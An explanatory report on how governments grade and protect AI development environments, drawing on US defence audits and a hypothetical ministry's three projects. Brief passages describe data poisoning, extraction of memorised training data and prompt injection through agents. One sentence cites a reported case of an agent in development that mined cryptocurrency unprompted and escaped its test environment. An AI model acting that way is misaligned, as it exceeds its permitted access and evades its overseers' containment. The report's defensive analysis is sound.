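# Security of Government AI Development Environments and the Risk of Uneven Protection Between Projects

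## What an AI development environment is and how governments grade its security

An AI development environment is the set of computers, networks, data stores, software and accounts that people use to build, train and test an AI system before it enters service. A large government has many of them. Some are in commercial clouds that an agency rents, others are on university networks or in contractors' offices, and a few are classified enclaves, which are closed networks that only vetted staff may use. Governments protect their environments to different standards, yet data, models, software and passwords move between them. Much of the public audit evidence on how well governments protect these environments comes from the United States.

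A hypothetical ministry has three AI projects. In project A, a university partner trains a model to map floods from public satellite images. In project B, an agency trains a model in its cloud on benefit claimants' records, hoping to catch payment errors. In project C, analysts in a classified enclave fine-tune an existing model by training it further on intelligence reports.

### From raw data to release

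Project B starts with the agency copying claimants' names, incomes and payment histories from the system that pays benefits into a store where engineers can work on them. The records then exist in two places, and a different set of people can read the second copy.

The engineers look through the data in notebooks, which are documents that hold code and its output together. An engineer who prints twenty records to check a date format saves twenty people's details in the notebook, perhaps without noticing. Caseworkers then label which past payments were wrong. Each label adds new information about a named person. The model learns from these labels, so anyone who changes them also changes what it learns.

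The environment also holds the code that cleans the records and runs the training, much of it built on libraries from the internet. During training, the machines save checkpoints, snapshots of the unfinished model that let a crashed job resume. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and the means to run it can use the model without its owner, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as good. Test results show which claimants the model misjudges and which inputs fool it. Logs and access keys also accumulate. The logs show who ran what and sometimes contain the data record that made a program fail. The keys are strings of characters that let a program open a data store or start a machine, and hurried engineers paste them into notebooks.

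At release, the team puts a copy of the weights, packaged with the software that runs them, into the live benefits system. Everything else stays where it was until someone deletes it. The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) lists the model's data, weights, test results and software packages among the items a team must dispose of when it retires a system. It also recommends a secure catalogue where other teams can find a model and fine-tune it for new tasks. A model can therefore remain in use after the project that made it ends, and its next users may work under different rules.

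### How this differs from ordinary software development

Programmers can write most of a payroll system using made-up employee records. Real records aren't needed until the program goes live on machines with stronger protection, so a loosely run development system is tolerable until then. Project B's development system can't be loosely run even at the start, because the model is trained on real records and that work begins in the first week.

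Some techniques reduce the amount of real data in the environment, though a team training on claimants' histories will usually still need some. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends masking, which replaces sensitive values with realistic false ones while keeping the overall distribution. It also covers differential privacy, which adds measured noise to hide individual records but makes the data somewhat less accurate. NSA warns that the computing power such techniques require may limit their use.

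AI teams also bring in a lot from outside, including code libraries, datasets and models that others have trained. An attacker may have altered the data so that a model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker chose, which is called data poisoning. NSA cautions against assuming that a dataset gathered from the web is clean, and warns that bad material can pass from one model into others built on it. DoD adds that a project may also unknowingly acquire compromised hardware and vulnerable cloud services.

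A finished model file may retain passages or records from its training data, whereas a compiled payroll program does not contain the payroll. This is known as memorisation, and an outsider may later extract the retained data. DoD's list of threats to development systems also includes attacks that infer whether a particular record was in the training data, without extracting it. For project B, that inference alone would be a leak, because it would reveal that a named person had claimed benefits.

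NSA advises that an organisation should generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input data. Under this guidance, the output of project C's model would have the same classification as the reports it processed. The guidance does not mention weights, but it would be odd to treat a model's output as secret and leave the weights that produce it on an open server.

### Three aims, and the grades built on them

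Security staff sort possible harms by which of three aims they undermine. Confidentiality means keeping information from people not entitled to it, integrity means keeping it unaltered, and availability means keeping it usable when needed. In project B, a stolen notebook is a loss of confidentiality, and a tampered label is a loss of integrity. An intruder who wipes the checkpoints a week before a deadline causes a loss of availability.

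American civilian agencies grade each aim separately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, defines three levels of impact from a loss in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. Impact is low if the expected adverse effect on the organisation, its assets or individuals is limited, moderate if it is serious, and high if it is severe or catastrophic. Radack (2004) explains in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* that an organisation can still perform its main functions after a low-impact loss, though noticeably less well. A moderate impact can include significant financial loss or harm to people, but not death or life-threatening injury. A high impact can include death, life-threatening injury or the loss of a main function.

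A system's grade for each security aim is the highest grade of any information in it. Radack also explains that system information, such as password files, must be protected at the level the most sensitive user data on the machine requires. The access keys in project B's notebooks are also system information, so their grade depends on that of the claimants' records they open.

Grading the aims separately matters for project A because its images are public, so there is little to keep confidential, but they still need protection from unauthorized changes. Radack gives an example of public information with low impact for confidentiality and moderate impact for both integrity and availability, and flood maps fit that pattern well.

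FIPS 199 excludes classified information and national security systems, so it does not apply to project C. It also grades systems only by the harm a security failure could cause. An agency considers likely attackers later, when it adjusts its safeguards to local threats.

FedRAMP, the US federal programme that vets commercial clouds for government use, has just replaced its low, moderate and high labels with lettered classes. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, Class B replaces low, C replaces moderate and D replaces high, while a new Class A is for providers working towards a higher class. These letters are unrelated to those of the ministry's projects. Agencies must still rate each of their own systems low, moderate or high, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. Older documents will continue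 to use the old names for years.

The defence department uses a different scheme for its cloud data, with four Impact Levels numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. The definitions below come from the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which assesses clouds for the department. "Controlled" information is unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard.

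| Impact Level | Information | Starting set of safeguards | Who may share the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public, or unclassified and of low sensitivity | FedRAMP Moderate | Anyone, including the general public |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | FedRAMP Moderate plus defence additions | Mainly US public bodies and firms that support them |
| 5 | Controlled information needing more protection; unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus defence additions | Federal or defence users |
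| 6 | Classified information up to SECRET | FedRAMP High plus additions for classified data | Federal or defence users, on dedicated infrastructure |

Material above SECRET falls under separate rules. The boundary between Levels 4 and 5 has moved since DISA issued that text in January 2025. According to *Understanding DISA's 2025 IL4/IL5 Changes* (2026), a paper by the security vendor Armis, DISA revised its guidance in July 2025 so that a project can no longer choose Level 5 for added assurance unless it is a national security system. Anyone grading a project near that boundary should check DISA's latest release.

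Britain classifies government information by both the damage a compromise would do and the interest hostile parties are likely to take in it, under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024). Most government information is OFFICIAL, where a compromise would normally do no more than moderate damage. The Cabinet Office accepts that foreign intelligence services may target some of it, and describes the aim as "proportionate rather than guaranteed protection". SECRET information needs dedicated, secured infrastructure that can withstand capable state attackers. For TOP SECRET information, the Cabinet Office assumes that such states will spend years and large sums on getting in. Staff vetting is stricter at higher tiers, from a pre-employment check at OFFICIAL to Developed Vetting for regular access to TOP SECRET.

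The OFFICIAL tier is broad, which causes some difficulty for AI work. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications*, guidance from an earlier version of the policy, places almost all personal data at OFFICIAL. Satellite images and a million benefit records would then sit in the same tier. The further marking OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE separates them, as does the Cabinet Office's remark that large collections of OFFICIAL data may need extra safeguards. Because a tier is too coarse to show whether projects A and B have the right protection, one has to look at their safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, has proposed a finer scale for AI, with five security levels that rank model weights by the attackers they should withstand.

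If the ministry applied each scheme in turn, its projects might be graded as follows. These grades are illustrative, and real grades would depend on details such as how the ministry uses the flood maps.

| Project | US civilian grade | US defence cloud level | British tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: public satellite images | Low for confidentiality, moderate for integrity | 2 | OFFICIAL |
| B: claimants' records | Moderate, perhaps high | 4 | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE |
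| C: intelligence reports | Outside the scheme | 6, if no higher than SECRET | SECRET or TOP SECRET |

### From a grade to safeguards

A grade protects a system only once someone translates it into controls, which are specific safeguards that an assessor can check. American agencies choose their controls from a catalogue, NIST's Special Publication 800-53. NIST (2025) issued the current release, 5.2.0, in August 2025, and most of its changes concern software updates and patches. An unsigned reference page, *NIST 800-53 Security Controls*, gives the total as 1,007 controls and enhancements in 20 families. The catalogue predates the current wave of AI, but much of it still applies. DoD refers AI teams to the control on integrity checks (SI-7) for their models as well as their software, and to the controls on code review, audit and monitoring.

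Nobody applies all thousand controls. Each grade has a baseline, the minimum set of controls, which system owners adjust to suit their system. This adjustment, called tailoring, is legitimate as long as the owner records what changed and why. Under DoD's guide, owners record deviations in the system's security plan and add any risk left open to a tracked list of things to fix. The British rule is stricter in that organisations may add to the Cabinet Office's baselines but may not go below them.

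Contractors' systems have a separate, smaller standard, Special Publication 800-171, which derives from the larger catalogue. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, reports that the Pentagon had planned to require outside certification of contractors' compliance, but halted that phase in July 2026 for a 60-day review and kept self-assessment. A ministry that sends data to a contractor under self-assessment relies largely on the contractor's own account of its compliance.

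The last step is authorisation, a named official's formal decision that a system may operate at a stated level of risk. DoD requires an authorisation for the infrastructure on which a team trains or runs a model, but not for the model itself. The model goes through an assessment, and the evidence is added to the infrastructure's file. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation, though the responsible official can demand one and should if the risk has changed.

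This spares teams a great deal of paperwork, but an approval can stay in force after the data becomes more sensitive. Suppose project B's cloud was approved when it held only payment totals, and the team later adds medical evidence from disability claims. The original authorisation would still be formally valid. DoD recommends reviewing a system's outputs and grade at every re-authorisation, if not sooner, but teams will catch the change this way only if they do the review.

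Cloud approvals are also easy to misread because they come in two parts. DISA first judges whether a commercial service is secure enough to host defence information at a given level. The official responsible for the project then has to accept the risk to that project's own data, including the risk from how the team has configured the service. FedRAMP divides approval in the same way, and it replaced the word "authorization" with "certification" for its own approvals because too many people had taken "authorization" to mean a blanket acceptance of risk across the government. An agency that defends project B by citing its cloud provider's certificate has addressed only the first part of the approval.

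The US Department of Defense has announced a replacement for its Risk Management Framework, the procedure behind these steps, with more automation and continuous monitoring, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025). The online library of the department's Chief Information Officer still lists the old framework's instruction.

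### Justified differences and unjustified gaps

These rules are meant to protect projects unequally. Project C's analysts need vetting and a closed network, but the university students on project A need neither because they are looking at pictures that anyone can download. A difference in protection is justified when it reflects differences in the projects' data, models or likely attackers. Giving every project the strictest protection would waste money and slow project A for no gain. The Cabinet Office calls security controls on information already in the public domain disproportionate.

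An unjustified gap exists when a project has weaker protection than its own required level, or weaker protection than other projects with the same needs. Project B has a gap if its level requires encrypted storage and the engineers' working copy is unencrypted, regardless of what the rest of the ministry does. It also has a gap if a neighbouring agency trains on the same claimants' records with much stronger controls and nobody can give a reason for the difference. A written reason helps an assessor distinguish justified differences from unjustified ones, but it is not enough on its own. A close deadline, for example, has no bearing on the data, the model or the attackers.

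Identical protection can also leave a project underprotected. If the ministry ran all three projects on project A's university network, they would be equally protected, but project C's reports would be exposed.

Whether a difference in protection is justified may also depend on which of the three aims it affects and on how the model is later used. Project A can have loose controls on who reads its images because they are public. But if the ministry later uses the flood model to direct rescue crews, loose controls on who can alter the training data become an unjustified gap, even though nothing at the university has changed.

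## What auditors found when they compared government AI projects

Between April 2019 and March 2020, auditors from the US Department of Defense examined six of the department's AI projects and found security weaknesses at every one. Several project teams replied that they had good reasons for not using a particular safeguard. Their disputes with the auditors show how hard it can be in practice to tell whether a difference in protection is justified. The department has since reorganised its AI work, and the findings don't describe those six sites today. Two newer reviews, both from 2026, cover the same department, so all of this evidence comes from a single government department.

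### Six projects out of 446

The older findings appear in DoD OIG's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020). The OIG, or Office of Inspector General, is the department's internal watchdog. Its auditors started with a list of 456 AI projects that was almost a year old and included some that had ended. They asked each part of the department to correct the list, which left 446 projects. (They separately criticised the department for having no accurate inventory of its AI projects and no guide to classifying AI data.)

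The auditors sorted the projects into six groups: one each for the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, one for defence agencies, and one for research and academia. They shuffled each group with a spreadsheet's random-number function and took the first project. If it did not meet the legal definition of AI or held no department data, they moved on to the next. This left four projects run by the armed services and two run by contractors, one for the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) and one for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), both parts of the department. The screening was imperfect. When the auditors visited, staff on the Army, Navy and Air Force projects told them that they were using public data or were not yet using department data.

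Findings from six projects can establish that a weakness existed, but not how common it was. If 61 percent of all projects had a weakness, a random sample of six would consist entirely of weak projects about 5 percent of the time (0.61 to the sixth power is about 0.05). Finding the weakness in all six would therefore rule out only rates below about 61 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. That limit doesn't apply here because the auditors took one project from each group, regardless of the group's size, and replaced unsuitable ones. DoD OIG calls the sample nonstatistical.

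At each site the auditors interviewed project managers, system administrators and security officers. They checked how people logged on, whether staff scanned for viruses and known software flaws, whether anyone monitored what users did, and who could physically reach the machines. They assessed the services against NIST 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and the contractors against the smaller NIST 800-171. These are ordinary computer-security checks, and the auditors did not report testing for poisoned training data or checking who could copy model weights.

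### The weaknesses at each site

| Weakness | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force | SCO contractor | DTRA contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak passwords or no second login factor | | X | | X | | X |
| Virus scans that missed subfolders | | | | | X | |
| Networks not scanned for known flaws | | | | | | X |
| Too little monitoring of users | X | X | | | X | |
| Idle sessions that did not lock in time | | | | X | X | X |
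| Poor physical security | X | X | X | | X | X |

A blank cell means only that the auditors reported no weakness of that kind. Each contractor has four marks, while each service site has one to three. The sample includes only two contractors, which is too few to draw conclusions about contractors in general.

At the Marine Corps site, staff needed an electronic card to enter the server room, but the auditors found the room's master key, which opened the door without a card, unattended on a desk. The chief analyst said he had forgotten to put it back in the safe. The server racks were also unsecured, the laptops did not require strong passwords, and the site had no full-time system administrator. Someone who picked up the key could have entered the room, would have had a better chance of guessing a password, and might have gone unnoticed for some time. The auditors do not report that anyone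 did so. However, they found that everyone who had used the network had permission to use it and that their privileges matched their jobs.

The SCO contractor's system administrator had set workstations to lock after 15 minutes without use but had never confirmed that the setting worked. The auditors watched the machines and found that they stayed unlocked for longer. His antivirus software was running, but it skipped subfolders, and he wasn't sure whether it could scan them. He fixed the lock during the visit and the scans afterwards. A reviewer relying on the contractor's own description would probably have passed both safeguards.

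The DTRA contractor had not scanned its network for known flaws because it had set no date for installing the scanning software on its workstations. DTRA later said the contractor did scan every week but had left out some equipment.

DoD OIG concluded that the four services had weaknesses because none had a process for continually checking that its controls still worked. It blamed the contractors' weaknesses on the agencies that had hired them, which had not verified compliance before awarding the contracts or during the work.

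Part of the unevenness came from the rules. Department systems without a second login factor had to use passwords of at least 15 characters. Contractors holding department data had no such minimum, because 800-171 sets no length and the department's Chief Information Officer had left the choice largely to them. A file could therefore lose some of its protection when it moved from a department laptop to a contractor's workstation, without anyone breaking a rule. This is an unjustified gap by the definition used here, because the data and the likely attackers would be the same in both places.

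### "The data is public"

Staff at the Air Force Research Laboratory said their project used data that anyone could obtain. The system administrator gave this as the reason idle sessions did not lock. The Army project's lead also said the Army project was using public data.

This defence is good as far as secrecy goes, but public data still needs protection from tampering, just as the ministry's flood images do. A session lock stops a passer-by from changing files on someone else's account. It has almost no drawbacks, so it is hard to see what the laboratory gained by leaving it off.

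The auditors replied that the Air Force data might become sensitive as the project went on, in which case the login arrangements would break the rules. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the project lacked the secrecy it needed on the day of the visit. Their case would have been stronger if they had asked about tampering.

### "The network is offline and we trust the staff"

The Marine Corps chief analyst said his systems faced no internal or external threat, because they had no internet connection and he trusted the people on the project. The DTRA contractor gave a similar reason for leaving equipment unlocked, saying that only authorised staff could get to it.

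Disconnecting a network removes a large class of attackers, and a team can reasonably drop some safeguards that exist only to stop them. But it doesn't stop someone in the room. The auditors pointed out that authorised staff can commit theft, sabotage or espionage, and the key on the desk gave other people the opportunity too. Most teams trust their colleagues, including teams that later discover a thief. That trust isn't a difference in the data, the model or the attackers, so it can't justify weaker protection.

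The Marine Corps had a better argument for one part of the finding. It explained in its formal reply that the system's authorisation included a waiver from the usual login technology. This was proper tailoring, because someone entitled to make the decision had made it and recorded it. The waiver justified the missing second factor but not the weak passwords, because Marine Corps policy requires complex passwords when a system can't support a second factor, and the laptops hadn't been enforcing them. The Marine Corps also said that the server room was inside a specially secured facility for classified work, which would have kept casual visitors away from the key.

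### "Our grade does not require it"

The Navy disputed the only finding against it. It had rated the system moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. The Navy said the physical safeguard the auditors wanted was an optional enhancement for systems with those ratings, and that neither the department nor the Navy had made it compulsory. The department redacted the safeguard's name before publication, so outsiders can't check the Navy's claim against the catalogue.

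The auditors correctly answered that a baseline is only a starting point. Under department instructions, owners are to add controls where local conditions and a risk assessment make them necessary. But the published reply cites no risk assessment showing that this site needed more than its baseline. On the rules alone, the Navy seems to have had the stronger argument at the time of the visit.

Its position was weaker for the months ahead. The project was a cloud environment meant to hold department data from other AI projects, and none of that data had arrived. A grade given while the platform is empty is a poor guide to what it will need once several teams are using it. The owner should grade it again for the most sensitive data it will hold and, if the grade is still moderate, write down why the extra safeguard isn't worth having.

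### "We will add protection when sensitive data arrives"

The Army made this case most fully. The general whose command ran the project wrote that the site handled no classified or controlled data, and that many protections would become compulsory only when it did. The project was small, with the equivalent of five and a half full-time staff plus one and a half for system administration and security. The general added that the auditors had told his staff at the end of the visit that they would treat these points as items for consideration, and as findings only if the site began to process classified data. The auditors published them as findings. In the readable part of their reply, they don't address his account of the visit, but they note that the project's lead had told them the project might use classified or controlled information in future.

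Delaying safeguards can be sensible, but only if someone keeps sensitive data out until they are running, and engineers under pressure are badly placed to do this themselves. The Air Force came closest to having such a plan. Its administrator named the more secure network to which the project would move, and the auditors confirmed that users of that network needed a second login factor. The published Army and Navy replies describe no comparable step for holding data back. Without one, the safeguards have no deadline, and the first sensitive file will probably arrive before they are running.

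The SCO's director said the contractor's building already had a guard patrol, badge readers and double-locked doors, and that one further safeguard was not worth the money. The auditors were unconvinced, because none of those measures recorded who touched the equipment that held the data. Still, they let him either explain how and when he would add the safeguard or send a signed document in which the SCO's information chief accepted the risk of going without it. Although the document would not make the equipment safer, it would show who was responsible for the decision, and a later assessor could ask that person whether the reasons still held.

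### What became of the 2020 recommendations

This part of the audit produced 27 recommendations, counting each one once for every organisation that received it. When DoD OIG published its report in June 2020, it listed 18 as "resolved", six as "unresolved" and three as "closed". "Resolved" means that managers had agreed to act or had proposed something suitable, but the auditors had verified the result only for recommendations marked "closed".

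For two of the three closed items, the auditors accepted that the Marine Corps site already had the safeguards in place. Only the third, on the SCO contractor's virus scans, records a fix. Five of the six unresolved items belonged to the Navy, which had contested the finding without responding to the recommendations. The sixth was the SCO's dispute over cost. DoD OIG asked the Navy and the SCO for further comments by the end of July 2020.

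The promises behind the 18 resolved items varied a good deal. DTRA reported specific work, such as new locks on equipment and login tokens for staff. The Army cited a regulation dated April 2019, the month the audit began, so the rule was already in force when the auditors found the weaknesses. They asked for proof that the Army would enforce it. The Air Force answered all five recommendations it received by promising a memorandum reminding officials to follow existing guidance. The auditors had found the Air Force weakness by examining computers, but they said they would close the items once they had the signed memorandum and had checked that it covered each point.

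### A shared data platform in 2026

Advana, short for Advancing Analytics, is a Defense Department-wide data store with analysis and AI tools, run by the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). In May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) from 437 systems belonging to at least 55 organisations. The DoD inspector general's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) reviewed Advana's connections. "DoW" stands for Department of War, the Defense Department's secondary title since September 2025.

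The auditors set out to test whether data reached Advana accurate and complete, not whether someone could steal it. Some of the controls they examined also determine who can access the data. They excluded 50 financial systems, which outside accountants audit every year, and looked at the other 387.

Of those 387 systems, 78 were connected to Advana without a data-sharing agreement. These agreements record what information will pass between two systems, how each side must protect it and who is responsible for problems. Another system, the Global Decision Support System, connected in November 2021 but did not get its agreement until October 2024, after the audit had started. If the ministry's benefits agency fed claimants' records into a platform without an agreement, the platform's staff might have no document specifying who was allowed to see them.

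The auditors then checked the access forms of all 29 privileged users, the people who could change a connection's settings or affect how data passed through it. Twenty-six of the forms did not support that access. Signatures were missing from 23, five supported only ordinary access, and 14 contractors' forms gave expiry dates that had already passed, in one case in May 2019. The auditors did not check whether anyone had extended those 14 dates. The office couldn't show from its own records why these people had privileged access, though this doesn't prove that they should have been denied it.

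Advana closed an ordinary account after 180 days without use, or when the user or a supervisor asked. A person who changed jobs and still logged in every few months could keep access indefinitely if their new supervisor didn't know about the account.

The auditors tested 20 controls on Advana and judged 15 effective. Ten of the controls mainly require the organisation to have a policy and procedures, and Advana passed all of them. It failed five of the ten that go further, so an agency that looked only at its policy documents would have rated the platform much higher than the auditors did.

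The figures for agreements and access forms are full counts, so they don't have the 2020 audit's sampling problem. They are solid evidence about Advana but don't cover other platforms.

### Why the two sides disagreed

DoD OIG made 12 recommendations and listed ten as unresolved after reading management's reply. Management rejected four of the ten and said it agreed with five others, but the auditors found its answers on those five incomplete. The department redacted the reply to the tenth.

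Officials told the auditors they had not thought the NIST requirements applied to every source system, and that staff shortages and turnover had made the problem worse. The auditors replied that the department's instruction allows no exceptions. An office can decide a control costs too much, but it must then document that it accepts the risk.

Management replied in writing that most connections to Advana are pieces of code that users write for themselves in notebooks, and that more than 10,000 people can write them. NIST's guidance was written for a dozen or so people managing formal links between systems. Management argued that nobody could review access forms for more than 10,000 users, so the office planned to cut the number of agreements and keep them only for data with unusual restrictions. It also objected that the forms in the audit were four years old and did not reflect its current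 procedures.

Management's argument has some merit, because a control designed for a few fixed links may not suit a platform like Advana. Most AI development environments work in a similar way, with engineers connecting to new data whenever they need it. But the auditors had asked about the dedicated links between Advana and its source systems, and about 29 people with special privileges, whose forms could be reviewed in an afternoon. The age of the forms is not much of a defense either, since they were the ones on file when the auditors requested them in April 2025.

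Advana's managers maintained agreements with financial systems and had built checks on the data coming from them. DoD OIG said it was unclear why they would not keep agreements with the other systems too. In its reply, management identified nothing about logistics or health data that would make an agreement less useful. The financial connections may have better controls because outside accountants inspect them every year, but that would not justify the difference.

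### The GAO's ten AI cases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the department's AI oversight, in October 2026. The review covers "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI systems safe, trustworthy and lawful. It is mainly about governance, so a good result would not show that a project had strong passwords or a locked server room.

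The Department of Defense divides its AI work under what GAO describes as a federated approach. The CDAO's office writes guidance and policy, while the services and agencies carry it out and find their own staff and money for it. Protection will almost certainly vary somewhat between projects under this arrangement, so someone at the centre has to notice when the variation becomes dangerous.

GAO surveyed ten services, agencies and commands about one AI case each. The results appear in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, a news summary of the review. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. At the level of individual cases the answers were patchier:

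- Four respondents said that no requirements for their case matched the department's Responsible AI principles.
- Four said their offices had not identified operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in service.

Officials had counted 378 AI cases across the department by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. GAO cautioned that its ten cases can't show how widely the findings apply, as EconoTimes notes. The findings also depend on questionnaire answers, which are weaker evidence than the 2020 auditors' visits. For example, a respondent who answers "don't know" about monitoring may be the wrong person to ask.

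The evidence about central oversight is firmer because it comes from the department's own records and officials. By February 2026, the office's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Oliverio (2026) also reported this shortage in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The council meant to help the services share information did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four organisations told GAO that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap. GAO recommended that the department establish a charter for the council and address the division's staffing, and the department agreed to both.

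According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, the Marine Corps told GAO in its survey reply that Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment. If so, staff had fewer ways to check their own AI on the network that best protected its data from outsiders. The ministry's project C could likewise have the least-examined model of the three projects while having the best-guarded data.

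## How one weakly protected project puts others at risk

The defence auditors judged each site separately, but AI projects share data, models, passwords and suppliers. A failure at one project can therefore harm another that has done everything its own security level requires. There appear to be no published figures on how often this happens between government AI projects, so the evidence comes from known methods of attack, incidents elsewhere and scenarios written by security agencies.

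### Copies of data and models

Suppose project B's agency sends its claimants' records to a contractor for labelling and to a university that studies the model's errors. A thief who steals the contractor's copy gets the same names and incomes as one who breaks into the agency's cloud, so the records are no longer confidential, however well the agency and the university guard their copies. AI work makes such copies more common. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in its *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which is about public bodies, that AI increases the movement of data between systems.

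Tampering with one project's data affects other projects only if they receive the altered data. An intruder who changes the university's copy damages only the university's research. But the contractor sends its labels back to the agency, so a false label there ends up in the agency's model. Extra copies improve availability, since the agency can restore lost records from another project's copy.

A stolen model can also help an attacker exploit systems that nobody has broken into. Someone who steals project B's weights from a test environment can run the model privately and try thousands of invented claims until some pass. Those claims will probably pass in the live benefits system too, because it runs the same model.

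An attacker who can write to the store from which other teams fetch the model can simply replace its weights. Ireland's NCSC describes a hypothetical case in which a state-sponsored group enters the development environment of a public body building a diagnostic tool. The group tampers with the model, which then leaks patients' data and gives wrong diagnoses.

### Passwords, keys and trusted links

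A researcher on the flood project might also do occasional work for project B and use one password for both. Anyone who steals that password from the university can log on to the agency's cloud as that researcher. The theft puts the confidentiality of claimants' records at risk if the account can read them, and also their integrity and availability if it can change and delete them. Ireland's NCSC notes that AI systems often need elevated access and that their credentials tend to multiply until they are hard to manage. The agency can cancel a stolen password, unlike a stolen dataset, but only if it knows about the theft and everywhere the password works.

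A trusted network link is a connection that one system accepts because of where it comes from. If project B's cloud automatically accepts files from the university's server, an intruder on that server may be able to send it malicious software without a password. Security staff call this move from one machine to another "lateral movement." All three aims can then fail in project B's cloud, depending on what the software does.

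AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, increase this risk because they often hold powerful credentials and connect to several databases. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, a method called prompt injection, and then act through the agent's connections. Agents can also cause security problems without an attacker. Ireland's NCSC cites a 2025 case in which an agent under development started mining cryptocurrency unprompted and used insecure connections to get out of its test environment.

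### Shared suppliers

Unrelated projects may still install the same code library or start from the same model. If an attacker corrupts that library or model, every environment that downloads the corrupted version loses integrity. Malicious code can then copy data and keys, which breaches confidentiality, or wipe the machines, which makes them unavailable.

In 2025 the Lazarus Group, hackers widely linked to North Korea, published malicious packages on npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code. They posed as recruiters and gave programmers coding tests that required the packages. Ireland's NCSC says that projects using the packages risked data theft, hidden backdoors and the compromise of their development systems. A supplier's failure can also interrupt services, for example when several public bodies rely on one company for live data.

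A shared supplier can harm several projects at once, even if they are all equally well protected. Uneven protection matters when one of the ministry's own projects is the supplier. If other teams fine-tune the flood model for their own work, they also take on the risk from the university's loose controls on training data.

### Harmless data that becomes sensitive when combined

Project A's flood maps are public, and a list of electricity substations may be too. A third dataset might show which substation supplies each hospital. Someone who combines them can work out which hospitals would lose mains power in a given flood. This is often called the mosaic effect. It compromises only confidentiality, and it can happen without a break-in, because the person may be entitled to see every dataset.

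The risk from combining datasets grows quickly with their number. Marion Royal, who ran the US government's public data site, Data.gov, said that nobody had considered this "mosaic effect" when the site opened in 2009, according to Route Fifty's *Worried about security?* (2014). The site grew from 47 datasets to more than 90,000 in five years. That raised the number of possible pairs from 1,081, which an official could check given enough time, to about four billion, not counting combinations of three or more.

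AI makes this kind of searching easier. HSToday's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes research by Simmons on public records requests. American agencies don't require people to say why they want a record, so someone could make a series of requests and use AI to reconstruct sensitive details of police work from the answers.

*Genesis Mission won’t eliminate data boundaries* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, gives the example of a model that one team trains on anonymised health data and another team later applies to infrastructure data from the same regions. Each use may comply with the rules, but together they may reveal something that neither team should know. The commentary doesn't report an actual leak, but the risk is plausible and shows a weakness in grading projects one at a time, because a project may deserve a low grade for its own data and still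 hold information that makes another project's data revealing.

### The arithmetic of a shared asset

When several environments hold the same secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that environment i leaks the asset during a year, so 1 − pᵢ is the chance that it doesn't. The symbol Π means that the values of 1 − pᵢ are multiplied together, which gives the chance that no environment leaks. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

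Suppose ten environments hold project B's records. Nine have a 1% risk of a breach each, and the tenth has a 20% risk. These figures are invented, and no agency could estimate its own risks so precisely.

| What the ministry does | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.9% |
| Halves the risk in the nine strong environments | 23.5% |
| Removes all risk from the nine strong environments | 20.0% |
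| Brings the weak environment to 1% | 9.6% |
| Deletes the weak environment's copy | 8.6% |

Suppose ten environments hold copies of the same data, and the risk of a breach is 20% in one and 1% in each of the others. Giving the weak environment ordinary security would lower the total risk more than making the other nine perfectly secure, mainly because the weak one has more risk to remove. Each percentage point cut from its risk lowers the total by about 0.91 points, compared with about 0.74 for the same cut in a strong environment. The first few points are probably also the easiest to cut, since they may need only a second login factor or a working virus scan. Deleting the weak environment's copy is better still if the work doesn't need it.

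The formula assumes that leaks in different environments are independent. A shared library breaks this assumption because one flaw may expose several environments at once. If each environment's risk stays the same, leaks are then concentrated in fewer years. The chance of at least one leak in a year could be as low as 20%, if every leak elsewhere coincided with one in the weak environment, or as high as 29%, if no two leaks fell in the same year. This concentration therefore has little effect on the chance of losing a secret, since one leak is enough.

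Whether losses are independent makes an enormous difference to availability. For example, the ten copies could be backups, with the same percentages as the chances of losing each one. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in a year is about 2 in 10 million trillion. If one piece of malware can reach them all, that chance could be as high as 1%.

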